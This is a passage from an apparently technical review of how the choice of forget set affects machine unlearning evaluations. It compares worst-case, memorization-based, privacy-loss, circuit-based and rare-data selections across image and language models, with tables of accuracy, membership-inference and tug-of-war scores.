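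Some exceptions appear on CIFAR-10 when the size of the forget set changes. When the forget set holds 1 per cent of the data, the gap widens from 3.67 to 4.36 for FT and from 1.66 to 3.62 for ℓ1-sparse. The increase comes from lower RA and TA, as both methods' UA and MIA scores stay within 0.2 points of Retrain's. FT's test accuracy falls to 85.51 with a standard deviation of 5.76, which suggests that some runs went badly. When the forget set holds 20 per cent, EU-k's gap widens slightly, from 4.39 to 4.75.

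SCRUB's second place looks unreliable. When Fan and colleagues used random labelling inside the search for the worst-case set, SCRUB's gap was 11.16, wider than on random sets, and its test accuracy was only 85.70. The gaps of FT and EU-k were also wider than on random sets, at 3.63 and 4.76. The relabelling-based methods again did much worse, with gaps between 25.00 and 45.27. Their failure is therefore a more dependable finding than the improvement in the other methods, which depends partly on how the search is set up.

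### Whole classes and image generators

On ImageNet, Retrain's UA fell from 72.92 for random classes to 45.92 for worst-case ones, while its MIA score barely changed, from 98.78 to 98.56. Even the worst-case classes are far from easy to classify for a model retrained without 90 per cent of their images.

FT and ℓ1-sparse stayed fairly close to Retrain on the worst-case classes, with gaps of 3.39 and 3.64. RL's gap was 26.00, similar to its 24.88 on CIFAR-10, but this time the MIA score contributed almost nothing to it. RL misclassified 99.89 per cent of the forget set, and its test accuracy was 44.04 per cent, compared with 66.68 for Retrain. Fan and colleagues give no results for these three methods on random classes, where RL may have damaged the model just as badly, so the experiment does not show that the choice of classes caused the failure.

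The evidence for image generators is even weaker. Stable Diffusion still produced pictures much like the original model's for the ten prompts chosen by the search, even after unlearning them. When it unlearned random prompts instead, it no longer produced accurate pictures for them. Both unlearned versions could still draw unrelated prompts.

These conclusions rest on example images, with no count of how often unlearning failed. Fan and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that researchers often score image generators by running a classifier on the pictures. Doing so here would have shown whether the examples were typical. The unlearning in this final test was also much gentler than in the search, so it is unclear whether the chosen prompts would still be hard to forget under stronger unlearning.

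## What "hard to forget" means, and other ways to choose the data

Fan and colleagues call a forget set hard if a model still does well on it after unlearning. Even Retrain does well on their worst-case sets, so a model must be able to learn to classify those images from the rest of the training data. Other researchers studied the same kind of data and concluded that it is almost trivial to unlearn.

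### What the search selects

A coreset is a subset of the training data that trains a model about as well as the full set. If the worst-case images are redundant, the rest of the data should be a coreset. To check this, Fan and colleagues removed worst-case sets of various sizes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained ResNet-18 on what was left. Its test accuracy was comparable to that of models trained on coresets from two purpose-built methods: EL2N, which ranks examples by the size of the model's errors on them, and GraNd, which ranks them by the size of the gradients they produce. On CIFAR-100, a model trained without the worst-case 5 or 10 per cent could beat one trained on all the data.

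The easiest-case set, found by reversing the search, also suggests that the worst-case images contribute least to test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Retrain's test accuracy is 94.66 per cent without the worst-case tenth of the data, 94.38 without a random tenth and 93.15 without the easiest-case tenth.

Fan and colleagues also ran the search on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using a model trained to tell blond hair from other hair. Blond women made up much of the worst-case set. Blond hair is correlated with being female in this dataset, so a model can use gender as a shortcut, which makes blond women easy to classify.

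On ImageNet, the 100 worst-case classes, most of them animals, had lower average entropy than the others, meaning that the model was more certain about them. The lower entropy is weaker evidence of redundancy than the coreset experiment, which measures what the model loses when the images are gone. A search for low loss tends to return classes the model is sure about, whether or not they are redundant.

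### Memorization and entanglement

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues identified two properties of a forget set that make unlearning difficult: how strongly the model memorizes the examples, and how entangled they are with the retain set.

They took the memorization score from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. For an example i, it is

P(correct on i, after training on all the data) − P(correct on i, after training on all the data except i)

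The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs. If models always classify an ordinary picture of a frog correctly when they have trained on it, and 98 per cent of the time when they have not, its score is 0.02. If another picture of a frog has the wrong label "truck", a model will almost never answer "truck" unless it has trained on that picture, so the picture's score is close to 1.

Memorization is closely related to Retrain's unlearning accuracy (UA). These networks fit nearly all their training data, so the probability of classifying an example correctly after training on it is usually close to 1. The memorization score is then roughly the probability of getting the example wrong without training on it. UA is the same kind of error rate averaged over the forget set, except that Retrain's training leaves out the whole set at once. A UA of zero therefore implies memorization scores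 near zero, so Fan and colleagues' worst-case sets consist of examples the model barely memorizes.

Entanglement is about the model's internal features, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before choosing a class. Zhao and colleagues define the entanglement score as

(spread of the retain set + spread of the forget set) / ½(d_R² + d_F²)

The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its images from their mean, and d_R and d_F are the distances of the two sets' means from the mean of all the data. The score is high when both sets have a large spread and nearly the same mean.

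To measure success, they use a "tug-of-war" score:

(1 − Δ_forget) × (1 − Δ_retain) × (1 − Δ_test)

Each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and Retrain on that set, as a fraction. A model that matches Retrain's accuracy exactly on every set scores 1. This score uses only accuracy, whereas the average gap also includes the MIA score. Zhao and colleagues also report a variant that replaces accuracy on the forget set with the MIA score.

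They built forget sets of 3,000 examples from the 45,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One set had the lowest memorization scores, one had the highest, and one had the scores closest to 0.5. These are some of the tug-of-war scores, with ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100:

| Method | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, high |
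|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.594 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |
| Random labelling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

On low-memorization sets, the original model scores about 0.98 without any unlearning, as good as almost any method. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such data is nearly trivial to unlearn and that doing nothing may be acceptable. On high-memorization sets, the original model is far from matching Retrain.

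The exceptions on CIFAR-10 are the two relabelling-based methods, which score best on the high-memorization set and fall well behind the other methods on the low-memorization set. After SalUn, accuracy on the low-memorization set was 81 per cent and the MIA score was 96, compared with 99.7 per cent and 1 for Retrain. Fan and colleagues found almost the same MIA scores on their worst-case set, 96 for SalUn and 0 for Retrain, so two groups that chose data differently saw the same over-forgetting.

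The pattern does not hold on CIFAR-100, where SalUn scored 0.964 on the low-memorization set and came within 0.1 points of Retrain's accuracy on it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, SalUn misclassified 45 per cent of the worst-case set from the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues used a larger network and tuned each method for the best tug-of-war score, so over-forgetting by relabelling may depend a lot on the settings.

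Zhao and colleagues' evidence on entanglement is harder to interpret. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by the distance of their features from the overall mean and took 3,000 from each of three parts of the list. As entanglement rose, the score fell from 0.944 to 0.759 for doing nothing and from 0.767 to 0.443 for random labelling. But the average memorization score also rose, from 0.084 to 0.390, so memorization could explain much of the trend. They treat the two factors as distinct, partly because each set contains images with every level of memorization, but the averages still differ. Entanglement is less likely to explain the memorization result, because the high-memorization set has the lowest entanglement score of its three and is still the hardest for most methods.

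Zhao and colleagues applied this result by splitting a mixed forget set by memorization and treating each part differently. On CIFAR-10, they left the low-memorization third alone, used fine-tuning to unlearn the middle third and used SalUn on the high-memorization third. This scored 0.965, while fine-tuning on the whole set scored 0.849. Computing exact memorization scores takes many training runs, but the model's average confidence in the right label during a single run is a good substitute. Its rank correlation with memorization was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100.

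### Whether Retrain should define exact unlearning

Fan and colleagues draw a different lesson from data that a model does not forget even when retrained without it. They write that this "prompts a reevaluation of [retraining's] appropriateness in defining 'exact' unlearning". If retraining without an image doesn't change how the model behaves on it, we can fairly ask what deleting the image achieved.

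This is a good argument when the aim is to take an ability away. Someone who wants an image generator to stop imitating a painter will not be satisfied if the model can still do it from other people's pictures. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary deletion request, because the model's ability comes from images that nobody has asked to remove. Requiring a visible change would also reward methods that make the model less confident about images it should recognise, which Fan and colleagues criticise in relabelling. They also use Retrain as the standard when they calculate the average gap.

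### The dispute on Fan and colleagues' own numbers

The easiest-case set lets us test the two meanings of "hard" against each other. Fan and colleagues ran Retrain and eight approximate methods on it, leaving out SCRUB, with a tenth of CIFAR-10 in the forget set. The last two columns come from applying Zhao and colleagues' formula to Fan and colleagues' average accuracies.

| Method | UA, easiest-case | MIA score, easiest-case | Average gap, easiest-case | Tug-of-war, worst-case | Tug-of-war, easiest-case |
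|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 43.18 | 67.72 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FT | 28.86 | 49.39 | 9.10 | 0.946 | 0.825 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 26.26 | 46.56 | 10.48 | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| RL | 22.84 | 92.51 | 11.40 | 0.972 | 0.793 |
| SalUn | 16.76 | 88.71 | 11.94 | 0.984 | 0.733 |
| BS | 17.55 | 34.93 | 16.94 | 0.426 | 0.676 |
| BE | 13.21 | 33.93 | 17.77 | 0.529 | 0.650 |
| EU-k | 9.48 | 19.27 | 21.90 | 0.921 | 0.627 |
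| CF-k | 0.10 | 3.09 | 27.24 | 0.997 | 0.562 |

CF-k, which had the smallest average gap on the worst-case set, has the largest here, because it barely changes the model. Its tug-of-war score is

- on the worst-case set, (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.0002) × (1 − 0.0032) = 0.997
- on the easiest-case set, (1 − 0.4308) × (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0125) = 0.562

If "hard" means that a method ends up far from Retrain, the easiest-case set is the hard one for the four methods here that don't change the labels. All eight methods misclassify fewer of its images than Retrain does, so they all under-forget as measured by UA, and they all have a larger average gap than on random sets. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods are not good enough even for the easiest data, but we would expect it if the data is heavily memorized and there is more to undo.

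For RL and SalUn, which set is harder to forget depends on the score. Their average gaps are about twice as large on the worst-case set, but their tug-of-war scores are lower on the easiest-case set. The MIA score causes the disagreement. With Zhao and colleagues' MIA variant, SalUn's score on the worst-case set drops from 0.984 to 0.035. On the easiest-case set, both methods produce models that make too few mistakes but predict with too little confidence, with lower UA and higher MIA scores than Retrain.

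The worst-case set exposes over-forgetting, while the easiest-case set mainly exposes under-forgetting. A method that does nothing will pass a test on worst-case data but fail one on easiest-case data, so the easiest-case set is the better check of whether a method has removed anything.

### Time needed to unlearn

In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) measure difficulty by how long unlearning takes. Their per-instance privacy loss is an upper limit on how much one example can change the distribution of models that training produces. They estimate it from the size of the example's gradient at 35 points during training, so an example that keeps producing large gradients has a high privacy loss.

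They prove that the number of steps sufficient to unlearn one example, using fine-tuning with added random noise, grows with the logarithm of the example's privacy loss. Their existing bounds for groups of examples were too loose to distinguish easy forget sets from hard ones, so they tested groups by experiment. They ranked the training images in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a collection of house numbers, by privacy loss and took five sets of 1,000 from evenly spaced parts of the ranking. They then fine-tuned on the retain set and counted the epochs until scores such as UA came within 5 per cent of Retrain's.

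Sets with higher privacy loss took longer to unlearn, with or without the added noise. Sepahvand and colleagues also ranked examples by privacy loss and by three other measures, including EL2N and Zhao and colleagues' confidence-based substitute for memorization. They compared the 600, 1,000 and 2,000 hardest examples by each measure, and the sets chosen by privacy loss took longest at every size.

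Counting epochs gives "hard" a concrete meaning that agrees with Zhao and colleagues. The worst-case set would take almost no time to forget by this measure, since even CF-k, which barely alters the model, already matches Retrain's UA and MIA score on it. But the experiments cover only fine-tuning and ℓ1-sparse, so they can't be used to predict what relabelling would do.

### Difficulty in language models

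In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) extend Fan and colleagues' search to language models, using TOFU, a dataset of facts about invented authors. They run the search in both directions to find samples that are easy and hard to unlearn, repeat it with five random seeds, and keep the samples that come up every time. For each group, they then trace the circuit, the connections inside the model that matter most for its answers.

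A new sample's difficulty depends on which of the two reference circuits its own circuit resembles more. If s_E is its similarity to the easy circuit and s_H its similarity to the hard one, the score is

(1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

With similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so the sample should be fairly easy. Computing the score doesn't require an unlearning run for each new sample, though tracing circuits takes a lot of compute. Hard samples relied more on connections in the later layers, close to the output.

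Cheng and colleagues used the scores to pick new forget sets and ran four unlearning methods on them. Unlearning efficacy is higher when the model's answers overlap less with the true ones. Average efficacy was 57.8 on TOFU's standard forget set, 43.7 on the hard set and 61.1 on the easy set. For NPO, efficacy fell by 18.3 points from the standard set to the hard set.

These figures show that the choice of samples matters, but efficacy doesn't measure distance from Retrain, so some of the difference could come from questions whose answers are easier to guess. The two groups also use "memorization" differently. Cheng and colleagues describe samples with low loss after unlearning as having "high memorization", but on images such samples usually have low memorization scores in Zhao and colleagues' sense.

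Measures of difficulty for language models don't agree with each other either. Feng and colleagues had proposed one based on how much a sample's likelihood changes when the model's weights shift slightly. Across TOFU, its correlation with the circuit-based score was −0.27, so samples that are hard by one measure tend, if anything, to be easy by the other.

### Rare personal data

In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) choose data by rarity instead. One of their datasets is a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while the Allentown code, 484, appears once. A random forget set will almost never include the rare codes.

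They compared three forget sets, each 1 per cent of the training data. The first consisted of random emails. For the second, they took the same emails and changed only the area code to the rarest one before training, so any difference between the first two sets must come from those three digits. They call these altered emails canaries. The third consisted of real emails with the rarest area codes.

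They measured leakage with membership inference attacks on the unlearned model and on Retrain. Leakage is the difference in attack performance divided by the performance on Retrain. Zero means the attack does equally well on both, a positive value means under-forgetting, and a negative value means over-forgetting. These are results for an attack based on the model's loss:

| Model and method | Random | Canaries | Rare codes |
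|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| GPT-2, EU-k | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Llama-2 7B, random labelling | −0.242 | −0.084 | −0.055 |
| Llama-2 7B, gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |

On GPT-2, changing only the area code raised leakage by about half after SCRUB and tripled it after EU-k. Wei and colleagues report that leakage was at least 20 per cent higher for rare data in most combinations of model, method, dataset and attack. The rare emails leaked more even before unlearning, which suggests that the model had memorized them more strongly and that the methods failed to eliminate the difference. Every method had a small computing budget, and SCRUB did barely better than no unlearning.

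The negative figures for Llama-2 go against the main result but fit the memorization explanation. Random labelling and gradient ascent push the model away from the forget set regardless of what it contains. They overshoot most on the ordinary emails, where there was less to remove.

In some benchmarks, the choice of examples matters much less. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Sijia Liu's group, reports that a random 5 per cent of the forget set can work about as well as all of it on WMDP (hazardous knowledge) and MUSE (books and news). The smaller sets need longer training. Pal and colleagues also describe work by Patil and colleagues, who drop 10 to 30 per cent of the forget set to protect the model's other abilities.

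The main types of forget set test different things:

| Forget set | What it tests | Error it mainly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Average performance | Either, if it is common enough |
| Worst-case or low-memorization | Redundant data that Retrain still gets right | Over-forgetting |
| Easiest-case or high-memorization | Unusual data that Retrain often gets wrong | Under-forgetting |
| High privacy loss | How long fine-tuning takes to match Retrain | Under-forgetting |
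| Hard by circuit | Facts a language model keeps repeating | Under-forgetting, if Retrain would not know them |
| Rare personal data | Privacy of people with unusual details | Mostly under-forgetting |
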